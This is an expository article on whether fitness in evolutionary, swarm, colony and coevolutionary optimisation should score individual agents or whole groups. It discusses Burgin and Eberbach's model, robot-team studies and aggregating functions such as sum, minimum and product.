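# Individual and joint fitness in multi-agent evolutionary optimisation

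## What do evolutionary, swarm and colony methods optimise?

Evolutionary algorithms, particle swarm optimisation and ant colony optimisation are families of computer methods that search for good solutions by trying many candidates and using the better ones to guide the choice of new ones. Engineers use them when there are too many possible solutions to check one by one, for instance when planning a route through a list of cities, setting the weights of a neural network or designing a circuit that sorts numbers. The three families were inspired by natural selection, flocks of birds and the scent trails of ants, respectively. They are heuristics, which means that a run of limited length often finds a good solution but is not guaranteed to find the best one.

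Evolutionary, swarm and colony methods all need a fitness function, which gives each candidate a score that guides the search. They also have a population, the set of candidates the algorithm holds at one time. Researchers often describe the population as a set of agents that act or search and affect one another. Yet the score usually belongs to a single agent, which Burgin and Eberbach find paradoxical in *Evolutionary Optimization in an Algorithmic Setting*.

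### One generation of an evolutionary algorithm

An evolutionary algorithm starts from a population of candidates, often random ones. Each candidate has a genome, the encoded description that evolution copies and varies. In a genetic algorithm the genome is typically a string of bits, in an evolution strategy a list of real numbers, and in genetic programming a computer program in the form of a tree. Burgin and Eberbach write one round of the process, a generation, in a single line:

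X(t + 1) = s(v(X(t)))

Here X(t) is the population at generation t. The variation operator v makes new candidates by recombining and mutating old ones, and the selection operator s favours candidates with better scores. Some programs apply selection before variation.

A sorting problem shows the loop at work. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts a list of numbers in order: each comparison looks at two positions in the list and swaps their contents if they are the wrong way round. Fewer comparisons make a cheaper network. For lists of 16 numbers, the best human design, from 1969, needed 60. Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, looked for short networks by evolving populations of 65,536 candidates for up to 5,000 generations. In each generation the program did the following:

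1. It decoded every genome into a network of 60 to 120 comparisons and scored the network by the share of sample lists that it sorted correctly.
2. It discarded the lower-scoring half of the population.
3. It recombined the survivors' genetic material. Chromosomes came in pairs, and the program cut each pair at a random point and joined the front of one chromosome to the back of the other.
4. It mutated the result at a rate of about one site in a thousand.
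5. It mated candidates that lay near each other on a grid and put their offspring in the parents' places.

Hillis started the search with 32 opening comparisons that most of the best known networks share. Typically, one good solution or a few with equal scores appeared early in a run, and their variants spread until they made up most of the population. The best network this procedure found had 65 comparisons.

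That network was the result. The other 65,535 candidates had supplied material and competition, but a user who wants to sort 16 numbers needs only one network. Burgin and Eberbach's general definition likewise sets the fitness of a population equal to that of its best individual. By that measure, a population with one excellent candidate and thousands of useless ones rates as highly as one in which every candidate is equally excellent. Many algorithms also use elitism, which carries the best candidate over unchanged so that the best result cannot get worse from one generation to the next.

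### Particle swarms

Particle swarm optimisation has no births or deaths. The social psychologist James Kennedy and the electrical engineer Russell Eberhart introduced it in 1995, having developed it from a simulation of flocking birds. *Particle Swarm Optimization* describes how they placed a "cornfield" at one point on a screen and had each simulated bird measure its distance from it. The program stored the best position each bird had visited and the best position visited by any bird, and it adjusted every bird's velocity towards both. The flock soon converged on the field. Kennedy and Eberhart then removed the rule that made each bird match its nearest neighbour's velocity, and found that the search was slightly faster without it.

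In the general method a particle's position x is a list of numbers that encodes one complete candidate solution, and its velocity v is the step that it takes next. The usual update has two lines:

v ← ωv + r₁ ⊗ (p − x) + r₂ ⊗ (b − x)

x ← x + v

The term p is the best position this particle has found, and b is the best found by any particle in its neighbourhood. The inertia weight ω controls how much of the old velocity is kept. The vectors r₁ and r₂ contain fresh random numbers between zero and a fixed maximum, and ⊗ denotes component-by-component multiplication. Poli, Kennedy and Blackwell (2007), in *Particle swarm optimization*, give settings of about 0.73 for ω and 1.5 for the maximum, and report that swarms of 20 to 50 particles are common.

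Suppose the task is to find the number x that minimises x². A particle has just moved from 3 to 4, so its velocity is 1 and its own best position is 3. Another particle has been at 1, the best position found so far. If both random numbers are 0.75, the first particle's new velocity is 0.73 − 0.75 − 2.25 = −2.27, and it moves to 1.73. Its score there is about 3, which is better than its previous best of 9 but worse than the swarm's best of 1, so the program updates that particle's p and leaves b unchanged. If the run stopped now, it would return the position 1, regardless of where the particles were.

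A particle's neighbourhood can be the whole swarm or a small part of it, such as the two adjacent particles on a ring. Information about a good position spreads more slowly around a ring, so the swarm is less likely to converge quickly on a mediocre one. Poli and colleagues note that when the neighbourhood is the whole swarm, the program needs to track only the best result so far and which particle found it.

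In an early test, Kennedy and Eberhart used a particle swarm to train a small neural network to compute "exclusive or", a logical function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had 13 adjustable parameters. Each of the 20 particles carried values for all 13, so the parameters were not divided among the particles. The swarm needed an average of 30.7 iterations to bring the error below the target, and its output was one trained network.

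Poli and colleagues are right that "problem solving is a population-wide phenomenon". They point out that a lone particle has almost no power to solve anything, since progress comes from particles exchanging good positions. This describes how the search works, but the fitness function still measures one position at a time.

### Ant colonies

Ant colony optimisation suits problems in which a solution is a sequence of choices. The standard example is the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest closed tour that visits each of a set of cities once, given the distances between them. Dorigo, Maniezzo and Colorni (1996), in *The Ant System*, address it with artificial ants that walk from city to city and leave behind a quantity representing pheromone, the scent real ants use to mark their paths.

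An ant in city i picks its next city at random from those that it has not yet visited, with this probability for city j:

P(i → j) = τ(i,j)^α η(i,j)^β / Σ τ(i,l)^α η(i,l)^β

The sum in the denominator runs over every unvisited city l. τ(i,j) is the pheromone on the edge between cities i and j, and η(i,j) is one divided by their distance, so nearer cities are more attractive. The exponents α and β set the relative weight of pheromone and distance. Suppose both are 1 and two cities remain, one at distance 2 with pheromone 1 and the other at distance 4 with pheromone 3. The products are 0.5 and 0.75, so the ant goes to the nearer city with probability 0.4 and to the farther one with probability 0.6. If α is zero, the pheromone has no effect and the ants search independently, preferring nearby cities.

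Once every ant has completed a tour, the program updates the trail. In the notation of Dorigo, Birattari and Stützle (2006), in *Ant Colony Optimization*, the rule is:

τ(i,j) ← (1 − ρ) τ(i,j) + Σ Δₖ(i,j)

On each edge (i,j), a fraction ρ of the old pheromone evaporates and each ant k deposits an amount Δₖ(i,j). This amount is Q/Lₖ if the ant used the edge and zero otherwise, where Q is a constant and Lₖ is the length of the ant's whole tour. If Q is 100, an ant with a tour of length 50 adds 2 units to each edge it used, while one with a tour of length 100 adds 1. Edges in short tours therefore gain pheromone faster, and later ants use them more often.

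Each ant builds a complete tour, and the program measures each tour separately. After every round it keeps the shortest tour found so far, and it prints that tour at the end. Dorigo and colleagues also stop a run when all the ants make the same tour, which they call stagnation, because the ants are then no longer trying alternatives.

Later versions rely even more on the single best ant. In two of the most successful, MAX-MIN Ant System and Ant Colony System, only one ant deposits pheromone at the end of each round, either the best of that round or the best of the run so far. Dorigo, Birattari and Stützle describe a second update in Ant Colony System, in which every ant lowers the pheromone on each edge just after crossing it, so that the next ants tend to go elsewhere. This update does coordinate the ants, and its purpose is to make them produce different tours from which the program can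 take the best.

### Coevolution

In the methods so far, a candidate's score depends only on the candidate and the problem. An ant's tour, for example, has the same length whatever the other ants do. In coevolution, the score also depends on other candidates that are evolving at the same time. Sometimes there is no other way to score a candidate. A strategy for a board game has no length or weight to measure, and the obvious way to score it is to play it against other strategies. The handbook chapter *Coevolutionary Principles* describes coevolutionary algorithms as methods for problems with no known function for evaluating a solution, which select on the combined outcomes of many interactions.

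In competitive coevolution, one side's success is the other side's failure. Hillis added it to the sorting problem because, after a few generations, nearly every viable network could sort most of the sample lists, so those lists no longer separated good networks from bad. He evolved a second population, the "parasites", alongside the networks. Each parasite was a set of 10 to 20 test lists, and its score was the number that the network at the same place on the grid failed to sort. Whenever many networks shared a flaw, parasites that exposed it multiplied. The best network from these runs had 61 comparisons, four fewer than the best without parasites and one more than the human record. Hillis reports that runs with parasites were consistently better and faster, but gives no averages. The figures of 61 and 65 are only the best results found with and without parasites, and Casas (2015), in *A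 review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing*, criticises the lack of tables and systematic comparisons.

The parasites changed how the program scored a network, but Hillis still wanted a single network as the result. He used the parasites to test the candidates.

Cooperative coevolution evolves several populations, each of which supplies one part or one agent, and scores the parts by how well they perform together. Kenneth De Jong and Mitchell Potter developed the standard scheme in the mid-1990s and first tested it on mathematical functions. To minimise a function of n variables, the program keeps n populations, one of candidate values for each variable. To score a candidate, it combines the candidate with a representative from each of the other populations, in the simplest version the current best, to form a complete vector. The function's value at that vector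 becomes the candidate's score. Each population evolves separately, and candidates breed only within their own population.

One of their test functions was Rosenbrock's, in which the variables depend strongly on each other. For two variables it is

f(x₁, x₂) = 100(x₂ − x₁²)² + (1 − x₁)²

and its minimum, zero, lies at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1. Consider the candidate value x₁ = 1, which is correct. If the representative from the other population is x₂ = 0, the assembled vector scores 100, while the wrong value x₁ = 0 scores 1. If the representative is x₂ = 1, the correct value scores 0 and the wrong one 101. The value under test has not changed, only its partner, and how to choose partners well is a problem in its own right.

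De Jong and Potter also applied the scheme to a robot, with separate populations evolving separate sets of rules that together determined its behaviour. Casas reports that some versions beat an ordinary genetic algorithm on the mathematical functions and others did not. He judges that this first paper indicates the method's potential without demonstrating its benefits.

### Searchers and members

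The word "agent" covers two different roles in these methods. In one, agents are searchers that share information to find a single answer, and any one of them may find it. Suppose a delivery firm has ten vans and a hundred addresses. Ant System could send out ten artificial ants, each of which would visit all hundred addresses and return with a tour. The ten tours would be alternative routes for a single van serving every address, and the firm would keep the shortest.

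The firm more likely wants to know how ten vans should divide the addresses among them. The answer is then the whole group of ten routes. Whether one van's route is good depends on the other nine, since even a very short route is useless if it leaves half the city without deliveries. The natural measure is a joint fitness function, written G, which scores the whole group on its common goal, such as the total distance driven to deliver to every address. Individual fitness, a score computed for one agent from its own performance, can mislead here in a way that it cannot for searchers.

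Keeping only the best agent at the end of a run shows whether the agents are alternative solutions or parts of a joint one. With a particle swarm, an ant colony or an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, the user loses nothing they wanted. With a team of ten delivery vans, keeping only one would leave most of the parcels in the depot.

Cooperative coevolution contains both roles. The fifty candidate values for x₁ in one population are searchers, since they compete for a single place in the vector. The values chosen for x₁ and x₂ are members, since neither is a solution alone. The function value of the assembled vector is a score for the group, which the program assigns to one part at a time. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm can also handle members if each genome describes a whole team. The candidates are then rival teams, so the algorithm selects between individual genomes, but the agents in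 each team are selected on a joint score.

Ant colonies seem to resist this classification, because the pheromone trail is a collective product. In an example from Dorigo and colleagues, ants walk in both directions around an obstacle, and one way round is twice as long as the other. Thirty ants arrive at each end in every unit of time. The first thirty at each end have no trail to follow, so 15 go each way. One unit later, the ants that took the short way from the far end have already come through, so the short branch carries a trail of 30 and the long branch a trail of 15. The next thirty ants therefore split 20 to 10, and before long all of them take the short way. No ant has walked both routes and compared them, so the comparison exists only in the trail that many ants made together.

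The colony achieves something that no single ant does, and the trail itself could be scored, for example by the average length of the tours that ants make when they follow it. Ant System does not compute such a score. Each ant's deposit depends on Lₖ, the length of its own tour, so a short tour earns the same credit whether it duplicates the others or differs from all of them. The trail is a shared record of which individual tours were good, and the program discards it at the end and outputs only the shortest tour.

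## Why does fitness usually belong to one individual?

Burgin and Eberbach think coevolution, particle swarms and ant colonies are potentially the most useful parts of evolutionary computation for expressing how several agents interact. They find it paradoxical that most applications use these methods to optimise the behaviour of a single agent, with the rest of the population as its environment, rather than to optimise a group of agents for a common goal.

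Burgin and Eberbach say that fitness usually belongs to one individual because the program optimises its fitness function for one individual and not for the population as a whole. This describes the algorithms accurately, but it nearly repeats the observation. Programmers are free to choose the fitness function, and Burgin and Eberbach later define one for a whole population without much difficulty. They do not explain why programmers so often choose a score for one individual. There are several plausible reasons, some better than others.

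### One good answer is often enough

Evolutionary, swarm and colony methods were developed for problems that need only one answer, so their agents search for that answer. Scoring these agents as a group can favour the wrong population. Suppose two populations each contain 100 candidate solutions, and lower scores are better. In the first, one candidate scores 1 and the other 99 score 100 each. In the second, every candidate scores 10. The second population has a much better average, but the user would want the first because it contains the best solution.

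Burgin and Eberbach's definitions fit agents that search for a solution. They define cooperative search as agents using one another's results to find an optimum, which particles and ants in swarm algorithms already do. Scoring candidates one at a time is not paradoxical if the user wants one answer.

This does not explain why people also score individuals when they want a working group. Part of the explanation may be habit. In embodied evolution, robots exchange and modify one another's control programs while they work, with no central computer in charge. *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics* (Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto, 2017) reports that early researchers used groups of fewer than ten robots as a parallel search for a good individual controller, while later ones wanted large swarms to develop collective behaviour. Yet in all the reviewed research that sets the robots a task, each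 robot still assesses its own performance independently of the others, as it did when the aim was a good individual controller.

Newer fields also tend to start with single agents. *SEA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that improve by accumulating knowledge in memory, measures one agent at a time and leaves groups of such agents to future work.

### Selection needs something to copy

An evolutionary algorithm can improve only what parents pass to their offspring, so a fitness score is useful to the extent that it reflects the genome the program will copy. Individual fitness often does reflect it, since a robot's genome shapes the behaviour being scored.

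A group score can break the link between a genome's quality and its chance of being selected. Suppose two teams each have ten robots with ten different genomes, and the robots collect objects. In one team, a single robot collects six objects and the others collect none. In the other team, every robot collects one. The teams score 6 and 10, so a program that keeps the better team discards the best genome. In *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009) explain that selecting whole teams of genetically different robots worked poorly in their experiments because good genomes can end up in bad teams and bad genomes in good ones.

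A group score causes trouble when the group's members have different genomes. If all ten robots in a team are clones, the team's score measures their one shared genome, and the problem disappears. It also disappears if each genome describes a whole team. In both cases, the score reflects the group's performance and belongs to a single heritable unit. The need for such a unit is a good reason to attach each score to one genome, but it does not require the score to measure one agent's performance.

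### Individual scores can be cheap and clear

In embodied evolution, nothing observes the whole group, so each robot has to calculate its own fitness on board. Bredeche and colleagues list typical measures, such as the number of resources collected or collisions suffered. Francesca and Birattari (2016), in *Automatic Design of Robot Swarms*, describe the same restriction for methods that design a swarm's control software after deployment. They add that this restriction limits what the robots can learn, and that the tasks in this research appear simpler and less varied than those studied with a central simulation.

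In simulation, a group's score can be easier to compute than individual scores. A program that simulates a swarm can count the objects in the nest at the end of a run, but working out how much credit each robot deserves is harder, especially when several robots moved the same object. Waibel and colleagues note that individual contributions to a team's performance are often difficult to estimate or monitor. Ease of computation is therefore a reason for individual scoring only where each agent's contribution is easy to observe.

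Individual scores also reflect each individual's own performance more clearly. In *Efficient Evaluation Functions for Evolving Coordination*, Agogino and Tumer simulated rovers that explore a plane and observe points of interest. When they gave every rover the group's score, a rover's score could rise or fall because of how another rover had performed. Evolution on the group score became less effective as they increased the number of rovers from 5 to 70, since each rover's own effect was harder to detect. A score that depends only on the rover's own observations avoids this problem.

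Even so, the rovers that Agogino and Tumer scored individually also did worse as the group grew, because more of them competed for the same sites. Each rover's score clearly reflected its own actions, but didn't measure how much it helped the group.

Individual scores can also be unreliable. In embodied evolution, a new control program takes over a robot wherever the previous one left it. Bredeche and colleagues point out that a good program may score badly because it started in a bad place. Some researchers reduce this error by testing promising programs more than once, which takes extra time.

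### Whole teams have enormous search spaces

In Waibel and colleagues' experiments, a robot's genome had 256 bits, which allows 2²⁵⁶ different genomes, or about 10⁷⁷. For a team of ten robots that may all differ, the number of possible combinations is:

(2²⁵⁶)¹⁰ = 2²⁵⁶⁰ ≈ 10⁷⁷⁰

If the robots are interchangeable, many of these combinations describe the same team in a different order, but counting each team only once reduces the total by a factor of at most 3.6 million, which is negligible at this scale. Each extra robot adds another 256 bits. Agogino and Tumer conclude that evolving controllers for an entire group as one unit is impractical for all but the simplest problems.

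The larger space is hard to search because the robots affect one another. If they did not, the program could find a good genome for each position separately, and ten robots would take ten searches of the smaller space. The number of combinations is therefore not a direct measure of difficulty. Interaction between robots also makes an individual score unreliable.

Some methods shrink the search without giving up the group's goal. Using teams of clones brings it back to 256 bits but rules out teams whose members differ genetically. Cooperative coevolution keeps a separate population for each agent and gives every candidate the group's score. Agogino and Tumer prefer this in some ways to evolving the group as one unit, although they consider it unlikely to work well with many agents. The size of the search space is a good argument for evolving agents separately, but agents evolved this way can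 still be scored on the group's goal.

### Two rovers and two sites

A smaller version of the rover problem shows how individual scoring can go wrong. Two rovers can each visit one of two sites, site A, worth 10, or site B, worth 6. The group score counts each site once, since a second visit provides no new information. If the program scores the rovers individually, each receives the full value of the site it visits, whether or not the other rover is there.

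| Positions of the rovers | Individual scores | Group score G |
|---|---|---|
| Both at A | 10 and 10 | 10 |
| One at A, one at B | 10 and 6 | 16 |
| Both at B | 6 and 6 | 6 |

A rover scores higher at site A wherever the other rover goes, so selection on individual scores favours rovers that go to A. Both end up there, and the group scores 10 instead of the 16 it would get if they split up. If they did split up, the rover at B could raise its own score from 6 to 10 by moving to A, but this would lower the group's score from 16 to 10.

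Even a perfect optimiser would send both rovers to A, because each rover's individual score is highest there. Adding up the individual scores would not help either. The sum is 20 when both rovers are at A and only 16 when they split up, because it counts the same information twice when both are at A.

If the user only wanted to know which site is the most valuable, both rovers would be right to go to A. Individual scoring would also be harmless if the sites were so far apart that each rover could reach only one. More generally, suppose the group's score is the sum of the members' scores, and each member's score depends only on its own behaviour:

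G = g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ

Any change that raises one member's score by 4 then also raises G by 4. The rovers do not meet this condition because the value of a visit to A depends on whether the other rover is already there.

Agogino and Tumer's full simulation has the same structure. Each site has a value, observations are worth less when made from farther away, and the group's score counts only the closest observation of each site. With 30 rovers and 30 sites, the individually scored rovers tended to head for the most valuable site in their area and neglect others. In a version where the sites kept changing, their performance improved at first and then declined as evolution continued. With only five rovers in the same large area, individual scores worked as well as the group's score because the rovers rarely interfered with one another.

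### How common is individual scoring?

Burgin and Eberbach's "most" is a judgement about the field in 2006, not a count of applications. Waibel and colleagues came closer to a count in 2009, when they sorted a sample of studies on evolving teams of agents by whether team members had identical or different genomes, and by whether selection acted on individuals or on teams. The studies came from robotics, combinatorial optimisation, artificial life, genetic programming and other fields.

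Of the 53 works in their map, 37 used identical genomes with team selection, and 19 used different genomes with individual selection, including six on embodied evolution. The other two combinations have five entries in total. A few works appear more than once because they compared several designs. In this sample, scoring the team was about twice as common as scoring individuals.

These figures are consistent with Burgin and Eberbach, who discuss particle swarms, ant colonies and coevolution, methods that people mostly use to find one good solution. Waibel and colleagues looked at work meant to produce teams. Most researchers who wanted a team scored the team, so fitness usually belongs to one individual in general optimisers but not in algorithms that design groups. The map is only a sample and leaves out cooperative coevolution, which Waibel and colleagues discuss separately. They also remark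 that researchers rarely explain their choice between individual and team selection.

Later reviews of robot swarms fit the same division. Francesca and Birattari found that in most of the notable work in evolutionary swarm robotics, all robots run identical software and the evolutionary algorithm scores the swarm as a whole. *A Survey on Swarming With Micro Air Vehicles* (2020) describes evolution as widely used to optimise a swarm-level objective. Embodied evolution is the exception because no central program can observe the group. *Recent trends in robot learning and evolution for swarm robotics* (Kuckling, 2023) reviews newer work on both approaches. There seems to be no published count of how many current studies score individuals and how many score groups.

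Some recent methods would be hard to classify in such a count because they give each individual its own fitness but base it on the group's performance. *SwarmCoDe* (2026), an algorithm for designing swarms that contain several kinds of robot, scores each candidate robot by its marginal contribution, which is the difference it makes to the swarm's performance.

### Putting good individuals into a group

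In *On the Cost of Evolving Task Specialization in Multi-Robot Systems*, Leopardi, Hamann and colleagues (2026) studied simulated robots that evolved alone and then had to work together. The robots moved objects from a source, across a slope, to a nest. A "generalist" carried objects all the way. Alternatively, a "dropper" could release objects on the slope so that they slid into a storage area, and a "collector" could take them from there to the nest. The researchers evolved each behaviour with a single robot in the arena, arguing that the task does not require close collaboration. They scored generalists and collectors by the number of objects in the nest, and droppers by the number in the storage area.

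Each evolutionary run took about ten days for generalists and two days for each type of specialist, so the team did only three runs per behaviour. It then tested robots in pairs, with ten trials per pair. Pairs of generalists did better than pairs of specialists. Two collectors had tied for the best individual score, and the team paired each with the best dropper. One of these pairs did best among the specialist pairs, while the other had the worst result of all.

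Leopardi and colleagues attribute the difference to how the collectors moved. The better partner covered the storage area fairly evenly, while the other circled on one side of it and could miss objects that had spread elsewhere. The individual score had not reflected this difference. With so few runs, the exact ranking of the pairs could easily change in a larger experiment. The generalists had also evolved alone, but they did well in pairs because each could complete the whole task without help. The specialists depended on each other, and no dropper had met a collector during evolution.

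In *Evolution of Collective AI Beyond Individual Optimization* (2024), Takata, Maruyama and colleagues compared individual and collective performance over 2,000 generations. They evolved a simulated agent with six chemical sensors and a small neural network that controlled its movement. During evolution, the agent was alone on a square field with five randomly placed patches of pheromone, and its fitness was the amount of pheromone it encountered in 1,000 steps. Every ten generations, the researchers put 1,024 copies of the best agent on a field of the same size. This field had no pheromone at the start, but each copy left a trail that the others could follow. The researchers defined collective fitness as the average amount of pheromone the copies gained. They measured it but never used it to select agents.

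In the run presented in detail, individual fitness levelled off while collective fitness continued to change. Collective fitness peaked around generation 500, when most copies sat still in dense local clusters and kept gaining pheromone. Later the clusters grew slightly and began to move around, and collective fitness fell back to roughly its level at generation 100. A lone agent behaved much the same throughout this decline. Across ten runs with different random seeds, agents that did similarly well alone formed groups with widely varying collective fitness.

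Takata and colleagues suggest that the decline came from random drift. Many different settings of the neural network are about equally good for an agent on its own, so selection on individual fitness does not favour any one of them. The settings can therefore change from one generation to the next without affecting a lone agent, even though the changes have a large effect on a crowd of 1,024. The two tied collectors in Leopardi and colleagues' experiment show the same weakness, because they scored equally despite a difference that mattered only once they had a partner.

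Takata and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that over-optimising individuals "almost always" makes the group less effective. Their results do not establish this. Individual fitness was flat while collective fitness fell, so the group's decline did not come from agents becoming better individuals. The proposed mechanism is also uncertain. The abstract links the decline to a weaker connection between what the agents sense and how they move, but in the later generations of the ten runs, a weaker connection tended to accompany higher collective fitness, with an average correlation of −0.41. The researchers never evolved agents on collective fitness, so the simulation cannot show whether a joint score would have preserved the performance of generation 500.

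## How can a population be given one joint fitness function?

Burgin and Eberbach keep a score for each member and combine the scores into one using a rule called an aggregating function. The choice of function matters because it can change which group in a set scores highest.

### Several algorithms and one cost

Burgin and Eberbach define their model using Turing machines, which are idealised computers used to reason about what programs can do. Their "parallel evolutionary Turing machine" runs several evolutionary algorithms side by side on one population. In each generation, every algorithm reads the whole population, applies variation and selection using its own fitness measure, and produces part of the next population. The union of these parts is the next generation. The process stops when a fitness measure for the whole population reaches its optimum.

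For a population of p members, that measure has this form:

G(X) = A(f₁(x₁), f₂(x₂), …, fₚ(xₚ))

Here fⱼ(xⱼ) is the score of member j and A is the aggregating function. Burgin and Eberbach treat the scores as costs, so lower is better. If three delivery vans drive 50, 30 and 40 kilometres and A is the sum, G is 120. A second formula of the same kind combines the costs of running the algorithms, so the total can also include the effort of the search. Burgin and Eberbach leave the choice of A open. The journal version of the model, *Cooperative combinatorial optimization* (Burgin and Eberbach, 2008), also aims to represent cooperation and competition in the whole population.

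### What counts as cooperation

In this model, a population cooperates in a given generation if G falls and competes if G rises, whatever its individual members did. A single member cooperates if G falls while every other member's cost stays the same, and competes if G rises under the same condition.

The definitions for single members give odd results. Suppose the first van finds a shortcut and drives 45 kilometres instead of 50. The other vans' costs have not changed and G falls from 120 to 115, so under the definition the first van has cooperated. Suppose instead that it takes over a delivery from the second van. Its distance rises from 50 to 55, the second van's falls from 30 to 15, and G falls to 110. Most people would call this cooperation, and it helps the firm more than the shortcut did, but it does not meet the definition because the second van's cost has changed.

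The definition of competition has the same gap. It counts a van as competing if the van gets lost and drives an extra 10 kilometres, but not if it saves itself 5 kilometres by leaving the second van 15 more to drive.

With most aggregating functions, including the sum, G never falls when one member's cost rises and the rest stay fixed. A member can then "cooperate" only by lowering its own cost, so the definition leaves out agents that raise their own cost to help others. The definition for the whole population does include the exchange between the vans, so a population can cooperate in a generation in which no member does.

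### What the theorems prove

Burgin and Eberbach's Theorem 7.1 gives three conditions under which evolution finds the best possible population:

1. The search stops only at the lowest possible value of G.
2. The search is complete.
3. The population cooperates in every generation.

The theorem concludes that the search will find the optimum in an unbounded number of generations and keep it from then on.

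The second condition already implies the first half of this conclusion. Burgin and Eberbach define a complete search as one guaranteed to reach a state that satisfies the stopping condition, if one exists. Here the stopping condition is the optimum, so a complete search reaches it whether or not the population cooperates. Cooperation can add only that the population does not lose the optimum afterwards.

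As defined, cooperation cannot do that either. It requires G to fall in every generation, which is impossible once G reaches its minimum. If the best division of the deliveries takes 100 kilometres and the vans have found it, they would have to drive less than 100 kilometres in the next generation. The search could stop at that point, but then there would be no later generations in which the optimum could be lost.

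The theorem works if the third condition requires only that G never rises. A complete search reaches the optimum, and the population stays there because G never rises. *Evolutionary Automata and Deep Evolutionary Computation* (Eberbach, 2024) gives the same argument for ordinary evolutionary algorithms, in which variation that can produce every candidate eventually produces the best one, and elitism keeps it. Burgin and Eberbach note that cooperation takes the place of elitism in their theorem, but in the corrected version cooperation is elitism applied to whole populations instead of to the best individual.

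In a related theorem, Burgin and Eberbach guarantee completeness by requiring that the search can move from any state to any other with a probability above zero. A population that never gets worse cannot meet this requirement, since it never moves from a better state to a worse one. Eberbach's later version applies the requirement to variation alone, so variation can produce any population and selection can still reject the worse ones.

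Even when corrected, the theorem offers little practical help, because a program that tried every possible division of the deliveries and kept the best so far would satisfy it. Burgin and Eberbach also conclude that cooperation speeds up convergence, but this follows from their definitions. They define the rate of convergence as the amount by which the distance to the optimum shrinks in one generation, and they count a population as cooperating exactly when that distance shrinks.

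Theorem 7.2 concludes that a complete search is not guaranteed to find the optimum if the population competes in every generation. The theorem's conditions contradict each other in almost every case, because a complete search is certain to reach the optimum from any start, but if G rises in every generation, the population can be at the optimum only at the start.

### What the model leaves to the designer

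The model specifies what the population should optimise, but not how selection should achieve it. Each algorithm selects by its own fitness measure, which the definition does not connect to G, and G only determines when to stop.

Combining agents' scores with a sensible function does not ensure that agents improving their own scores will improve the group's. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* considers the requirement that any change that improves every agent's score also improves the group's. The sum, mean and minimum all meet this requirement, yet some systems that meet it quickly evolve to the worst possible group score.

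Suppose the joint fitness of two agents is the sum of their scores, where higher is better, and each agent can help the other by giving up 2 points to give it 3. If both help, each scores 1 and the sum is 2. If only one helps, it scores −2, the other scores 3, and the sum is 1. If neither helps, the sum is 0. Any change that raises both scores raises the sum, as required. But each agent scores 2 points more by not helping, whatever the other does, so selection on the agents' own scores leads to the outcome with the lowest sum.

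Burgin and Eberbach use the term "synthesis problem" for choosing members and scores so that G reaches its optimum. Theorem 7.1 solves this problem only by assuming that G improves in every generation, which is what the designer has to achieve.

### Five teams and six ways to score them

Suppose teams of three rovers explore an area, and a rover's individual score is the number of sites it observes. Higher scores are now better. The table compares five teams under five aggregating functions. The last column gives a task score, the number of different sites the team observed.

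| Team | Rovers' scores | Sum | Mean | Minimum | Maximum | Product | Different sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 64 | 12 |
| B | 4, 4, 4 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 64 | 4 |
| C | 3, 6, 6 | 15 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 108 | 9 |
| D | 1, 6, 11 | 18 | 6 | 1 | 11 | 66 | 11 |
| E | 12, 0, 0 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The sum favours team D. It rewards total output and ignores who produced it, so it rates team E, in which one rover does everything, as highly as team A. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination (2026)* rejects total output as a measure of a group's success for this reason, among others. A total does not penalise a group in which one agent works and the rest benefit, and it ignores whether agents were eliminated along the way. The paper instead uses a "stability score":

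S = max(0, αP + βV − γC)

P is the group's productivity, V is the share of agents that survive, C is the frequency of conflict, and α, β and γ are weights. When setting the weights, the designer has to decide in advance how much productivity the group may trade for fewer conflicts.

The mean and the sum rank teams of equal size in the same order, but they differ when teams can grow. If team D gains a fourth rover that observes two sites, its sum rises from 18 to 20 and its mean falls from 6 to 5. The mean falls even if no other rover had observed those two sites, so it can penalise a useful rover. The sum instead rewards a larger team even when the new rover only repeats what the others have done.

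The minimum favours teams A and B because their weakest rovers do better than those of the other teams. It suits tasks in which one failure ruins the result, such as holding a line of signal relay stations. Its drawback for evolution is that most improvements don't change it. In team D, the rover that observes 11 sites could observe 20 and the minimum would still be 1. *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization (2026)* makes the same objection to using the minimum to combine the interests of several decision makers. The problem is worse in team A, where all three rovers are tied at 4. No improvement to a single rover can raise the minimum, so an algorithm that changes one rover at a time gets no guidance.

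Team C has the largest product. For a given total, the product is greatest when the scores are equal, so it rewards both output and balance. However, a single zero score makes the whole product zero. If the second rover in team E began to observe five sites, the product would still be zero, and selection would not favour the improvement. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences (2026)* avoids this by adding 1 to each score, taking the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n numbers) and subtracting 1 again. The second rover's improvement then raises team E's score from 1.35 to 3.27. The paper also reports the sum and the minimum, so a reader can see whether a group produces a lot, whether any member scores poorly and whether the scores are balanced.

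The mean, the product and the minimum belong to one family, which *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier (2025)* uses for positive scores:

Mₚ = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here p is a number the designer chooses, not the size of the population. At p = 1 the formula gives the mean. As p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, which ranks teams of equal size in the same order as the product, and as p goes to minus infinity it gives the minimum. For team D these three values are 6, about 4.04 and 1, and p = −1 gives about 2.39. Lowering p gives more weight to the weakest members. Values above 1 favour the strongest, and as p grows without limit the formula approaches the maximum. By setting p, a designer can choose how much inequality to tolerate instead of picking an extreme.

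### The maximum and the best individual

The maximum favours team E, where two of the three rovers do nothing. It is formally a joint fitness function because it gives the whole population one score, but optimising it means optimising the best individual. Burgin and Eberbach's general definition of an evolutionary algorithm already scores a population this way, as does Eberbach's 2024 paper. Adding the maximum as an aggregating function does not resolve their paradox.

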